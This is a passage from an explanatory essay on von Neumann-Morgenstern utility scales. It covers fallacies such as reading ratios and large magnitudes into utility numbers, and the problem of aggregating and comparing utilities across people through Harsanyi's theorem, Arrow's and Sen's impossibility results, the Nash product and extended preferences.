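- The ranking of outcomes satisfies the axioms of extensive measurement too.

The proof first shows that adding a person with zero well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse, so the neutral level and the critical level are the same. It then shows that the value of an outcome is an equally weighted sum of people's well-being.

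This result requires comparisons between people. Nebel also considers a fixed population in which each person has a ratio scale but we cannot compare one person's scale with another's. If we drop the second condition and adapt the others, one person must be a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the social ranking. The value of an outcome must again be a weighted sum, but if two people had positive weights, changing one person's unit could change which outcome was best.

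People who care about equality will reject the fourth condition. They may think one person at 10 is better than two people at 4, since each population is perfectly equal and the first has the larger total. If both populations gain ten more people at 4, the first still has the larger total, 50 against 48, but it is now unequal, so they may prefer the second. This violates independence for outcomes, even if every life has a real zero and everyone agrees where it is.

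## What mistakes come from reading ratios and sizes into utility numbers?

People often reason about utility numbers as if they were prices or weights. In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa list several such fallacies, three of which concern a single agent.

### "She prefers A because its utility is higher"

In vNM theory, A has the higher utility because she prefers it, so its higher utility can't explain her preference. HET Website's *The Early Debates* stresses that the theory starts from preferences between lotteries and derives the utilities of outcomes from them.

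Changing the scale doesn't reveal this mistake, because A has the higher number on every scale. But she would have the same preference without the numbers. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) points out that it makes no sense to ask someone "what is your von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function?", a question nobody could have conceived of before 1944. We have to ask about lotteries instead.

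Once we have worked out an agent's utilities from some of its choices, we can use them to predict others. *Pinpointing Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an agent who is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1/500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale, and also between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. A sunny day is therefore worth 1/0.3 sandwiches, and should be exactly as good as a 1/150 chance of being a whale. The utilities explain why these three preferences fit together, but they don't explain why the agent has the first two.

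### "Of two lotteries with equal expected utility, the less variable one is better"

This counts risk aversion twice. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of their money in pounds, like Ana's and Ben's. An even chance of £100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 5, the same as £25 for certain. That is £25 less than the average payout of £50, so expected utility already accounts for the agent's risk aversion.

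Suppose an adviser scores options by subtracting a tenth of the variance in utility from expected utility. The gamble's utilities are 10 and 0, so the variance is 25 and the gamble scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, the same as £6.25 for certain. The adviser would therefore tell the agent to take £7 instead of the gamble, although the agent prefers the gamble to £24.

*Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) explains that the risk premium depends on how sharply the utility function curves. If the agent is more cautious than the square-root function implies, we should use a more sharply curved one.

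Replacing the variance with the standard deviation makes the rule independent of the unit, but the rule still leads to bad choices. Let home have utility 0 and the month by the sea utility 2. A 10% chance of the month, with home otherwise, has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Subtracting one standard deviation gives a score of −0.4, below the 0 for staying at home, so someone following the rule would turn down a free chance of a month by the sea. Subtracting any fraction of the standard deviation, however small, has the same effect when the chance is small enough.

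Penalizing variance in money, as Pratt's approximation does, counts risk aversion only once, because amounts of money don't already reflect an attitude to risk. A similar defence is available for Allais's proposal, described by HET Website, that a lottery's value depends on both the mean and the variance of utility. If these utilities measure strength of preference without using gambles, the variance term need not count risk aversion twice. But then they are not vNM utilities, and the agent will generally violate independence.

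Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, favours another way to give risk a separate role, called rank-dependent utility. It applies an increasing function φ to the probability of getting a given outcome or anything better. With a chance p of the better of two outcomes, the lottery's value is

φ(p) × U(better) + (1 − φ(p)) × U(worse).

If φ(p) = p², an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 1/4, so the agent is more cautious than U alone implies. The weights still sum to one, so changing the zero or unit of U doesn't affect the ranking. A chance of something better with no risk of something worse is always an improvement, because φ is increasing.

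### "The larger difference is the stronger preference"

On the seaside scale, the step from home to the weekend is larger than the step from the weekend to the fortnight. Luce and Raiffa object to inferring that the agent wants the first change more, because the theory contains preferences between lotteries, not between changes.

Changing the zero and unit doesn't reveal this mistake either, but the exponential format does, because it reverses the order of the two differences. We can correctly say only that the agent prefers the weekend to a gamble with equal chances of the fortnight and home.

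Von Neumann and Morgenstern encouraged the confusion. Wakker notes that they wrote in several places that their method lets us order utility differences, though they said in a footnote that such language was "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion". Wakker still hopes for a single notion of utility that applies with or without risk. He compares it to mass, which became central to physics only when different ways of measuring it gave the same result.

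It is a fallacy to treat utility differences as matching strength of preference by definition. It is reasonable to hope that they match, and an experiment could support this.

### "The month is twice as good as the fortnight"

A ratio of utility levels depends on where we set the zero, so this claim is incomplete until we add a reference point. It is true if we measure utility as the difference from the utility of home.

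*Pinpointing Utility* recommends always stating the zero and the unit, as in saying that being a whale for a day is "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day". The unit is the difference between a normal day with a sandwich and one without. The statement does not mean the agent would rather be a whale for a day than have 500 sandwiches, or that two sandwiches are as good as a 1/250 chance of being a whale. The second sandwich may be worth much less than the first. One commenter compares this to geography, where the distance from Hawaii to the equator can be a unit of distance but Hawaii itself can't.

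We can do any arithmetic with utilities as long as the conclusion stays the same under every positive affine transformation. The post's wording is too strict when it says that, apart from comparing utilities and taking expectations, "No other operations are defined." This would rule out dividing one utility difference by another, which the post itself recommends.

The post also tells readers to take the absolute value of the unit. This ensures that better outcomes get higher numbers even when the unit is a change for the worse, such as going from a normal day to a day with flu. Choosing an improvement as the unit has the same effect. A ratio of differences is invariant with or without the absolute value.

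### Percentages and guarantees

In another of the post's examples, someone in hell must choose between a date with Satan, a month as a whale in a lake of fire, and having the universe turned into paperclips. The post gives the best option a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. We could instead assign 0 to the lake of fire.

| Option | Post's scale | Zero at the lake of fire |
|---|---|---|
| Date with Satan | 1 | 1 |
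| Lake of fire | 0.999 | 0 |
| Paperclips | 0 | −999 |

The lake of fire is 0.1% worse than the date on the first scale and 100% worse on the second, but on both scales it is exactly as bad as a lottery that gives the date with probability 0.999 and paperclips otherwise. Going from the date to the lake of fire can be a very large loss, because the paperclips are so much worse than either.

The post calls its scale "dimensionless" and suggests it might offer the kind of insight engineers get from the Reynolds number, a ratio that helps predict how fluids flow. The word is defensible, since 0.999 is a ratio of utility differences and has no unit. But as a commenter points out, the ratio depends on three outcomes. If someone choosing lunch also has an option at 0.999, each option is equivalent to a gamble with the same odds between the best and worst outcomes of its own choice, but we can't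 infer that equally much is at stake.

Approximation guarantees have a similar problem. Computer scientists often prove that an algorithm's answer is within 10% of the best possible. This makes sense for the length of a delivery route, because length has a real zero, but not for utility, whose zero is arbitrary. Suppose three options have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, so the second is within 10% of the best. Adding 90 to each gives 100, 99 and 90, and now even the worst option is within 10% of the best. Subtracting 9 instead gives 1, 0 and −9, and the second option achieves 0% of the best.

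A guarantee that the algorithm always gets at least 90% of the way from the worst option to the best is invariant. It means the algorithm's choice is at least as good as a 90% chance of the best option and a 10% chance of the worst. But the guarantee is weak if the worst option is terrible, since the lake of fire would meet even a 99.9% threshold. Measuring from a realistic alternative, such as doing nothing, is often more informative.

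### Multiplying utilities

People often estimate the value of a risky option by multiplying the probability of success by the utility of success. On the first seaside scale, this gives 0.5 for a 50% chance of the fortnight and 0.48 for an 80% chance of the weekend. On the second scale, it gives 66 and 73.6, which reverses the order.

The mistake is to leave out the utility of failure. If failure means being at home, which has utility 32 on the second scale, we have to add 0.5 × 32 to the first figure and 0.2 × 32 to the second. The totals are 82 and 80, which restores the original order. The shortcut works only when failure has a utility of zero.

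Moving the zero point of a utility scale can also reverse a ranking based on the product of two utilities. For example, someone might rate jobs by multiplying a score for the work by a score for the city. They can avoid the problem by multiplying each job's gains over stated reference levels instead. Moving the zero points doesn't affect these gains, and changing the units multiplies every product by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same.

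We still need a reason to multiply. *Pinpointing Utility* stresses that utilities belong to whole outcomes, so the theory does not guarantee that the work and the city have separate utilities. Sometimes the structure of the problem gives us both a reason to multiply and a zero point. When we multiply years of life by their quality, zero years is a natural zero because quality makes no difference if there are no years.

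### "This outcome has utility 10¹⁰⁰"

If we divide every utility by 10¹⁰⁰, an outcome with a utility of 10¹⁰⁰ now has a utility of 1, and the agent makes all the same choices. The size of a utility number is meaningful only once we have specified a zero and a unit.

Let home be 0 and the fortnight 1. An outcome with utility 10¹⁰⁰ is then so good that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of it, with home otherwise, is exactly as good as the fortnight for certain. The agent would give up the fortnight for a bet that pays out only if a fair coin lands heads 332 times in a row. (They would refuse if it had to be 333.)

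We therefore can't use the large number as an independent reason to take the bet. If the agent would refuse it after careful thought, the outcome's vNM utility is not 10¹⁰⁰. An outcome might contain 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, but the number of lives equals the utility only if each life adds as much as the first and we use one life as the unit. If no outcome has a utility above 3 on this scale, the agent never gives up the fortnight for a gamble that offers less than a 1/3 chance of some outcome, however good, and home otherwise.

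A better argument for huge utilities uses a chain of less extreme judgements. Suppose 50 outcomes follow the fortnight, each better than the one before. The agent regards each outcome, including the fortnight, as exactly as good as a 1% chance of the next one, with home otherwise. Each step multiplies the utility by 100, so the last outcome has a utility of 100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰. An agent who accepts all these judgements but refuses the coin bet has to revise one of them or reject an axiom.

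### Comparing numbers from separate measurements

Suppose an interviewer scores home as 0 and the fortnight as 1, and gets 0.6 for the weekend. Another interviewer scores the flu as 0 and the month as 1, and gets 0.53 for the weekend from the same agent. On the second scale, home is at 0.33 and the fortnight at 0.67, so the weekend is still 60% of the way between them. The lower number doesn't mean that the agent likes the weekend less.

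To put two sets of utilities on the same scale, we need two outcomes that appear in both, and we have to assume that the utility difference between them hasn't changed. Abdellaoui and colleagues could compare their two utility curves because both started with the same first step, from 5,000 francs to t₁. Even if the weekend's position between home and the fortnight did fall, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the agent likes weekends less or fortnights more.

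Fitting utilities to inconsistent choices adds another complication. One common model says that the agent picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the utility of A minus the utility of B. The amount of noise in the choices then sets the unit. If a rested agent picks the weekend over home 88% of the time, the fitted difference is 2. If the same agent picks it only 62% of the time when tired, the difference is 0.5. It would be a mistake to conclude that the weekend now matters a quarter as much, because the agent may just be paying less attention. If tiredness affects every choice in the same way, all the differences shrink by the same factor and their ratios survive.

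*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) also fits utilities to choices that contain errors. It proves that one of the best-fitting utility functions is at or below all the others at every point. This comparison depends on how we fix the scales, because adding a constant to the lowest function could raise it above the others without changing the preferences it represents.

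### Confusing utility with pleasure or money

If we put the zero at a day as a whale and use the gain from a sandwich as the unit, a normal day has a utility of −500. This means only that the agent would give up a sandwich for any chance above 1/500 of a day as a whale. It doesn't mean that a normal day is miserable, because, as *Pinpointing Utility* points out, nobody experiences a utility. Moving the zero to a normal day would remove the minus sign without making the day any more pleasant.

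A unit of utility isn't worth a fixed amount of money either. For the agent whose utility is the square root of money, going from £100 to £400 adds 10 units, and so does going from £400 to £900, although the first gain is £300 and the second is £500.

The post gives a similar warning about years of life, using a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling your remaining lifespan and a 40% chance of immediate death. If your utility is proportional to the years you have left, the gamble multiplies your expected utility by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so you should take it, and take it again each time you survive. Planning to take it ten times multiplies your expected utility by about 6 but leaves you only a 0.6% chance of surviving.

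Someone who refuses the gamble might still think that every year matters equally. The post treats arguments for that view as irrelevant to utility if they have nothing to do with uncertainty. This goes too far, since an argument that doesn't involve uncertainty could still persuade someone to accept more gambles. But until it does, their vNM utility is not proportional to years.

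## Why can the utilities of different people not simply be added?

Suppose Ana and Bo are choosing between the coast and the mountains for a holiday together. Ana's vNM utility is 10 for the coast and 0 for the mountains. Bo's is 0 for the coast and 6 for the mountains. The coast has the larger total, 10 against 6. But if we double Bo's utilities, which changes none of his preferences, the mountains have the larger total, 12 against 10.

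Each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. We can therefore replace Ana's utility u with au + b and Bo's utility v with cv + d, where a and c are positive and need not be equal. The coast's total minus the mountains' total is then

a(u(x) − u(y)) + c(v(x) − v(y)) = 10a − 6c.

The zeros cancel, but the result still depends on the units. The coast has the higher total if c is less than 5/3 of a, and the mountains do if c is more. If Ana and Bo had both preferred the coast, both terms would have been positive and the coast would have had the higher total in any units. So without a common unit, adding utilities can settle a choice only when nobody disagrees about it.

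### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi tried to derive the sum from more basic principles. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Greaves states it with three conditions:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, by how good the lotteries are all things considered, satisfies them too.
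- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking therefore orders lotteries by the sum of people's expected utilities, provided we choose a suitable vNM utility function for each person.

To see why, let W be a vNM utility function for the overall ranking. By the third condition, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility are equally good overall, so W depends only on people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's expected utilities, and it averages the values of W in the same proportions. Only a linear function does this, so

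W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant,

and the third condition lets us choose positive weights.

This result is substantial because it means that gains in Ana's utility trade off against gains in Bo's at the same rate however much utility each has. Greaves notes that people who think equality matters in itself have a reason to reject the third condition. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 10 and which gets 0. Each has an expected utility of 5, so the condition makes the toss exactly as good as 5 each for certain, even though the toss always leaves someone with 0.

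But the theorem does not determine the relative weights of u and v. One overall ranking might use W = u + v, which favours the coast, and another might use W = u + 2v, which favours the mountains. Both rankings satisfy all three conditions.

Nor can we pick out W = u + v as the ranking that treats Ana and Bo equally. If we double Bo's utilities, so that v′ = 2v, the ranking that favours the coast becomes u + ½v′ and the one that favours the mountains becomes u + v′. A weight of 2 on Bo's old scale is the same thing as a weight of 1 on his new scale. The theorem can promise an unweighted sum only because we are free to choose units that make every weight equal to 1. To choose those units we must already know the overall ranking, so we can't use them to find it. (Whether the utilities in the sum measure well-being is a further question.)

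### Which rules need which comparisons?

In 1970 Sen introduced the social welfare functional, a general way to study such rules. It takes a list of utility functions, one for each person, and returns a ranking of the options. If two lists differ only by a permitted change of scale, the functional must return the same ranking for both. A choice of which changes to permit is called an informational basis.

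The table shows whether three rules meet this requirement. The sum adds up people's utilities, maximin ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off, and the Nash product multiplies people's gains over the disagreement point. "Yes" means that no permitted change of scale can alter the rule's ranking. Letters with the subscript i can differ from person to person, and other letters are the same for everyone.

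| Informational basis | Permitted change | Comparable between people | Sum | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparability | φᵢ(uᵢ), each φᵢ increasing | Neither levels nor differences | No | No | No |
| Cardinal, no comparability | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Neither levels nor differences | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | φ(uᵢ), φ increasing | Levels | No | Yes | No |
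| Cardinal, comparable units | auᵢ + bᵢ | Differences | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cardinal, full comparability | auᵢ + b | Levels and differences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximin requires different people's utilities to have a common zero. In the holiday example, the worse-off person has a utility of 0 at either destination, so maximin ranks the two equally. If we add 1 to Bo's utilities, the lowest utility is 1 at the coast and 0 in the mountains, so maximin favors the coast. If we add 1 to Ana's instead, it favors the mountains.

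Adding different people's utilities requires more than being able to compare their levels. Two people with utilities of 0 and 9 have a larger total (9) than two people with 4 each (8). Taking the square root of every utility keeps all the levels in the same order, but the totals become 3 and 4, so the second pair now has the larger total.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, calculate how much information comparable levels add. Suppose there are no ties. With two people and two options, there are only four possible combinations of preferences. If we can also compare levels between people, we can rank all four combinations of a person and an option, such as Ana at the coast and Bo in the mountains, and there are 24 possible rankings.

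### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the basis in the table's top row leaves no acceptable rule. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, restates the theorem for social welfare functionals. If there are at least two people and three options, no functional meets all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain. It gives a ranking for every possible list of utility functions.
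- Weak Pareto. If everyone prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. Its ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- Non-dictatorship. There is no person whose ranking always becomes the social ranking.
- Ordinal non-comparability. Its ranking stays the same if we apply a different increasing function to each person's utilities.

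The proof is short for two people if we also assume that only the utilities matter, not which options they belong to. Suppose Ana prefers one option, Bo prefers the other, and the rule ranks Ana's choice higher. We can turn their four utilities into those of any other conflict between them by shifting and stretching each person's scale separately. So the rule must rank Ana's choice higher in every conflict, which makes her a dictator. If it ever ranks Bo's choice higher, he is a dictator for the same reason.

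The only other possibility is that every conflict is a tie. Suppose Ana and Bo have utilities of 0 and 3 for option p, 1 and 1 for option q, and 2 and 2 for option r. Ana prefers q and r to p, while Bo prefers p to both. So p ties with q and with r, which means q and r tie. But Ana and Bo both prefer r to q, so a tie between q and r violates weak Pareto.

Sen proved that the conditions are still inconsistent if we replace ordinal non-comparability with cardinal non-comparability. So although vNM utilities contain more information than an order, the extra information is not enough for any rule to satisfy all the conditions.

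The reason is that a cardinal scale carries no more information than an ordinal one when we look at only two options. Suppose we replace Bo's utilities of 0 and 6 with 1 and 100. This keeps their order and looks like an arbitrary distortion, but 16.5v + 1 gives exactly the same numbers. More generally, if φ is any increasing function, we can set

a = (φ(v(y)) − φ(v(x))) / (v(y) − v(x)) and b = φ(v(x)) − av(x).

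Then av + b equals φ(v) at both x and y, and a is positive because φ preserves the order of x and y. So any two utility functions that rank a single pair of options the same way are positive affine transformations of each other on that pair.

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) uses this fact to derive Sen's result from Arrow's. Nebel starts with any list of utility functions and distorts it by applying a different increasing function to each person's utilities. For any two options x and y, each person has a positive affine transformation that takes their original utilities for x and y to the distorted ones. Applying these transformations to the original utilities for all the options leaves the ranking of x and y unchanged, by cardinal non-comparability. The resulting utilities match the distorted ones at x and y, so by independence the distorted list also gives the same ranking of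 x and y. The ranking therefore depends only on the order of each person's utilities, and Arrow's theorem applies.

A cardinal scale adds ratios of utility differences to an order. A ratio other than 1 or −1 requires at least three outcomes, but under independence, the rule cannot use a third outcome to rank two others.

### How the Nash product escapes

The Nash product uses a third outcome. It ranks options by

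Π(uᵢ − dᵢ) = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where dᵢ is person i's utility at the disagreement point. As with the scores for jobs and cities, multiplying gains over a reference level gives the same ranking whatever zeros and units we choose, so each person can have a separate scale.

Suppose Ana and Bo both stay home if they can't agree, and staying home has a utility of −5 for Ana and −2 for Bo.

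| | Ana's gain | Bo's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Mountains | 5 | 8 | 40 |

The mountains win. If we double Bo's utilities, his gains become 4 and 16, and the mountains still win, by 80 to 60.

The rule violates independence. Suppose Bo's utility for staying at home falls from −2 to −6. The products are now 15 × 6 = 90 for the coast and 5 × 12 = 60 for the mountains, so the coast wins, although neither person's utility for either destination has changed. Bo does worse because he has more to lose if they fail to agree. That may reasonably describe how bargaining goes, but it is an odd reason for the coast to be the better destination overall.

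The rule is also incomplete because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, it does not cover options that leave someone no better off than at the disagreement point. If two people are both worse off, for instance, their losses multiply to a positive number, so larger losses would give a higher score.

### Do these escapes avoid comparing people?

Arrow and Sen thought the impossibility theorems showed that social choice requires comparisons of welfare between people. Most social choice theorists now reject this, because several rules satisfy every condition except independence. One is the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option. It uses only the order of each person's preferences, so changing anyone's utility scale doesn't affect it. Relative utilitarianism uses cardinal utilities, but changes of scale don't affect it either, because it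 gives everyone's best and worst options the same scores before adding utilities up.

Baccelli argues that these rules bring back comparisons between people in another form. Some numbers can be compared between people without a common unit, such as the ratios of utility differences that Pratt used to compare two people's risk aversion. Relative utilitarianism relies on ratios of this kind. The Borda count relies on the number of options each person ranks below a given one, which is also comparable between people.

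Under independence, a rule can't use these numbers, because we can't calculate them from two options alone. In a choice between only the coast and the mountains, the Borda count gives one point to each. Suppose we add a city break, which Ana ranks last and Bo ranks between the other two. The mountains now get three points, one from Ana and two from Bo, while the coast gets two, both from Ana. The city break changes the result because the rule uses it to compare Bo's preference with Ana's.

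This account also fits the Nash product, though Baccelli says only that the analysis applies to it within limits. With the original disagreement point, moving from the mountains to the coast multiplies Ana's gain by 3, while moving from the coast to the mountains multiplies Bo's by 4. The rule compares these proportions instead of differences in utility, and it selects the mountains because 4 is more than 3.

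We can even avoid this result without giving up independence. Suppose each person's utility is on a ratio scale and always positive. Then we can rank options by the product of everyone's utilities, each raised to a positive power. Changing one person's unit multiplies every option's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Sen's argument no longer works, because changing the unit can turn utilities of 2 and 6 into 4 and 12 but not into 2 and 8. Baccelli takes this to show that we can keep both independence and non-comparability, though theorists often suppose we must choose between them. But the rule needs a non-arbitrary zero for each person's utility, which preferences between lotteries do not provide. Fixing everyone's zero also leaves some information that is comparable between people, as d'Aspremont and Gevers observe.

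Baccelli concludes that social choice requires comparing people, either in welfare or in some other respect. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond, whose survey Baccelli discusses, had dismissed a similar claim as trivial, since even choosing a dictator means comparing people in some respect. Baccelli replies that the claim explains why dropping independence helps.

Baccelli is right about how the rules work. But even if numbers are comparable in this sense, we may not be able to tell from them whose preference matters more. Someone can be among the tallest 10% of the population and the heaviest 20%, and we can compare those percentages without learning how to trade centimetres for kilograms. Similarly, the claim that quadrupling Bo's gain should outweigh tripling Ana's is an ethical judgement, which does not follow from the mathematical fact that 4 is more than 3. The rules that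 escape Arrow's theorem all need some judgement of this kind, and we cannot get it from the utilities.

### Real changes and changes of unit

So far we have assumed that a rule must give the same ranking when everyone's utilities are rescaled. Sen pointed out a problem with this in 1977. If all the numbers double, we may have halved the unit, or everyone may really be twice as well off. The same ranking is clearly required only in the first case, but a social welfare functional can't distinguish the two cases because its only input is the numbers.

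Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, develop this into an objection. We can read the numbers in their example as life expectancies, which is one interpretation they suggest. Two people can expect to live 40 and 70 years under policy x, or 50 years each under policy y. Suppose the minimum acceptable lifespan is 25 years. If both policies give everyone at least that much, we maximize the total years lived. Otherwise, we maximize the shorter of the two lives.

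| Situation | x | y | Minimum | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 25 | x, by the total |
| Lives half as long, in years | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | 25 | y, by the shorter life |
| Lives half as long, in half-years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 50 | y, by the shorter life |

The top and bottom rows have the same lifespan figures but different rankings. The rankings can reasonably differ because 40 half-years is a much shorter life than 40 years. But a social welfare functional that satisfies independence must rank the policies the same way in both rows, so it can't represent this rule.

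Morreau and Weymark's solution is to use scale-dependent social welfare functionals, which take a list of scales as well as a list of utility functions. If we change the numbers and the scales together in a way that preserves what the numbers mean, the ranking must stay the same. Independence applies only while the scales are fixed. We can then choose any ranking that satisfies the other conditions on one list of scales and use invariance to translate it to the others. This removes the impossibility even when utility is ordinal and not comparable between people.

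Nebel goes further and removes the numbers. In his framework, a rule ranks options by people's actual levels of well-being, just as we can talk about masses without mentioning kilograms. Doubling all these levels is then always a real change, so the arbitrariness of units gives us no reason to require the ranking to stay the same.

He illustrates this with a rule that makes no comparisons of well-being between people. The rule divides each person's gain or loss by a fixed reference amount of that person's well-being, then adds up the results. Suppose choosing the coast over the mountains gives Ana a gain of 10 on her scale and Bo a loss of 6 on his, and their reference amounts measure 5 and 4 on those scales. Ana's gain then counts as 10/5 = 2 and Bo's loss as 6/4 = 1.5, so the rule ranks the coast above the mountains.

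If we double Bo's numbers by changing his unit, his reference amount measures 8, his loss is 12/8 = 1.5, and the rule still selects the coast. But if the destination really matters twice as much to Bo's well-being, his reference amount still measures 4, his loss is 12/4 = 3, and the rule selects the mountains. A change of unit therefore doesn't affect the choice, while a real change in well-being can, as it should. Yet the rule violates the invariance condition in Sen's theorem, because that condition also requires the choice to stay the same when the change in well-being is real.

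Whether this objection succeeds depends on what utility is. If utility only represents preferences between lotteries, the invariance condition is justified, because doubling Bo's utilities doesn't change those preferences and so represents no real change. If utility is a real quantity, such as how good an outcome is for Bo, it could double without any change in his preferences, and the objection succeeds.

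One could defend invariance for a real quantity by arguing that nobody could detect such a doubling. Nebel replies that we can't rule out an evil demon who fakes the external world, but that doesn't make a real world the same as a fake one. We might also detect the change indirectly, if we had reason to think the mountains had become the better choice overall. He accepts that undetectable facts about well-being count against a theory, other things being equal, but doesn't think they refute it.

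The rule Nebel proposes on Harsanyi's behalf does not settle where Ana and Bo should go. Dividing by 5 and 4 is the same as giving their utilities weights of 1/5 and 1/4. If Bo's reference amount had measured 2 instead of 4, his loss would have been 3 and the mountains would have come out ahead from the start. The rule gives Harsanyi's weights a meaning that stays the same when the units change, but we still have to find the right reference amounts. We could work backwards from firm judgements about other choices that affect both people, but someone without such judgements has no way to start.

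## What could fix a common unit between people?

In the holiday example, Ana's utility is 10 higher at the coast and Bo's is 6 higher in the mountains. To say which destination has the larger total, we have to compare a unit of Bo's scale with a unit of Ana's. Their preferences between lotteries don't determine that comparison, so we need other evidence about Ana and Bo, or an ethical judgement about how much each person's gains should count.

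### Robbins and the sceptics

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons doubted that we could ever have such evidence. He argued that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody could discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every pleasure and pain.

In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that comparing different people's utilities involves a value judgement, which science can't supply. Mises Wire points out that he did not say such comparisons are meaningless, though people often credit him with that stronger view. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in 1997, he describes the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender" (Robbins, 1997).

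Arrow called comparisons of intensity meaningless. *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) distinguishes this claim from Arrow's later objection that we can't get reliable evidence for such comparisons. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026), the mainstream view in social choice theory still rules them out.

Yet people make interpersonal comparisons all the time. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) gives an example in which four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y. Knowing only this, Pearce would pick x. Then a messenger explains that the four children can choose from 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness and will get treatment only under y. No child's preference has changed, but Pearce now picks y, as almost anyone would.

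Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, take it as given that some comparisons of well-being between people are true. For example, someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region loses less well-being than the child can expect to gain.

These examples are good evidence that there is something to compare. But they are easy because the gains are so unequal that almost any exchange rate gives the same answer. The holiday choice depends on whether a unit of Bo's utility is worth more than 5/3 of a unit of Ana's, and everyday judgement is rarely that precise.

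The further evidence that could help depends on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, we could compare brain states. If it consists of things like friendship and knowledge, we could compare people's circumstances. The problem is hardest if well-being is getting what you prefer, because each person's preferences form a separate ranking.

### Would you rather be Ana or Bo?

Harsanyi's solution was to use extended preferences. An observer imagines being Ana, with Ana's tastes, and being Bo, with Bo's tastes. An extended preference is a preference between such positions, such as being Ana at the coast and being Bo in the mountains.

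If the observer's preferences between lotteries over these positions satisfy the vNM axioms, they give us a single utility function for all the positions. Suppose the observer is indifferent between two lotteries:

- a one-third chance of being Ana at the coast, and otherwise being Bo at the coast
- a one-third chance of being Ana in the mountains, and otherwise being Bo in the mountains

Then one third of Ana's gain from the coast equals two thirds of Bo's loss. Ana's gain is twice Bo's loss, so the coast has the larger total utility.

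Greaves and Lederman take each object of an extended preference to be a possible world together with a person's place in it. This is their answer to the worry that it is incoherent to want to be someone else, since Ana could not have been Bo. We can prefer one place to another without thinking we could get there, just as a sick person can prefer to be well when there is no cure.

The harder problem is that another observer might answer differently. Harsanyi thought that fully informed observers would all agree. People's preferences differ because of causes such as genes and upbringing, so he proposed including these causes in the description of each position. Everyone would then rank the positions the same way.

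Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. In one of Broome's examples, your preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on your age t, and this function represents them:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is 3.85 at age 40 and 3.93 at age 60, but this doesn't mean you would rather be 60. If we multiply U by 100/t, the new function represents the same preferences as U at each age, but it falls from 9.63 at age 40 to 6.55 at age 60. A formula that predicts everyone's preferences from their genes and upbringing has the same problem, because we can still rescale it separately for each person.

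Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he values knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Both can know exactly what each life is like and what caused them to want it.

If observers disagree, we have to combine their extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, find that doing so leads to a problem like the one in Arrow's impossibility theorem, and recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

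Extended preferences can also conflict with people's preferences about their own lives. Suppose Olga wants to be an academic and Neil wants to be a banker, but each has more talent for the other's career. Everyone, including Olga and Neil, would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic. If we respect these unanimous preferences and also let Olga and Neil judge their own careers, we get a cycle:

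- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic.

Harsanyi avoided such cycles by requiring every observer to accept each person's ranking of their own possible lives. But Olga may value scholarship so much that she would rather be an academic with a banker's tastes than a banker with those same tastes. Greaves and Lederman argue that a rational, well-informed person could have this preference.

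Broome has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being, but concludes that the comparisons must rest on something other than extended preferences.

### Counting noticeable differences

Another proposal uses the limits of perception. Luce pointed out in 1956 that nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. You may therefore be indifferent between n grains and n + 1 for every n, and still prefer a sweet cup to an unsweetened one. Your indifference is then not transitive, which violates the vNM axioms.

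We can represent such preferences with a utility function u and a threshold δ, where you prefer x to y exactly when

u(x) − u(y) > δ.

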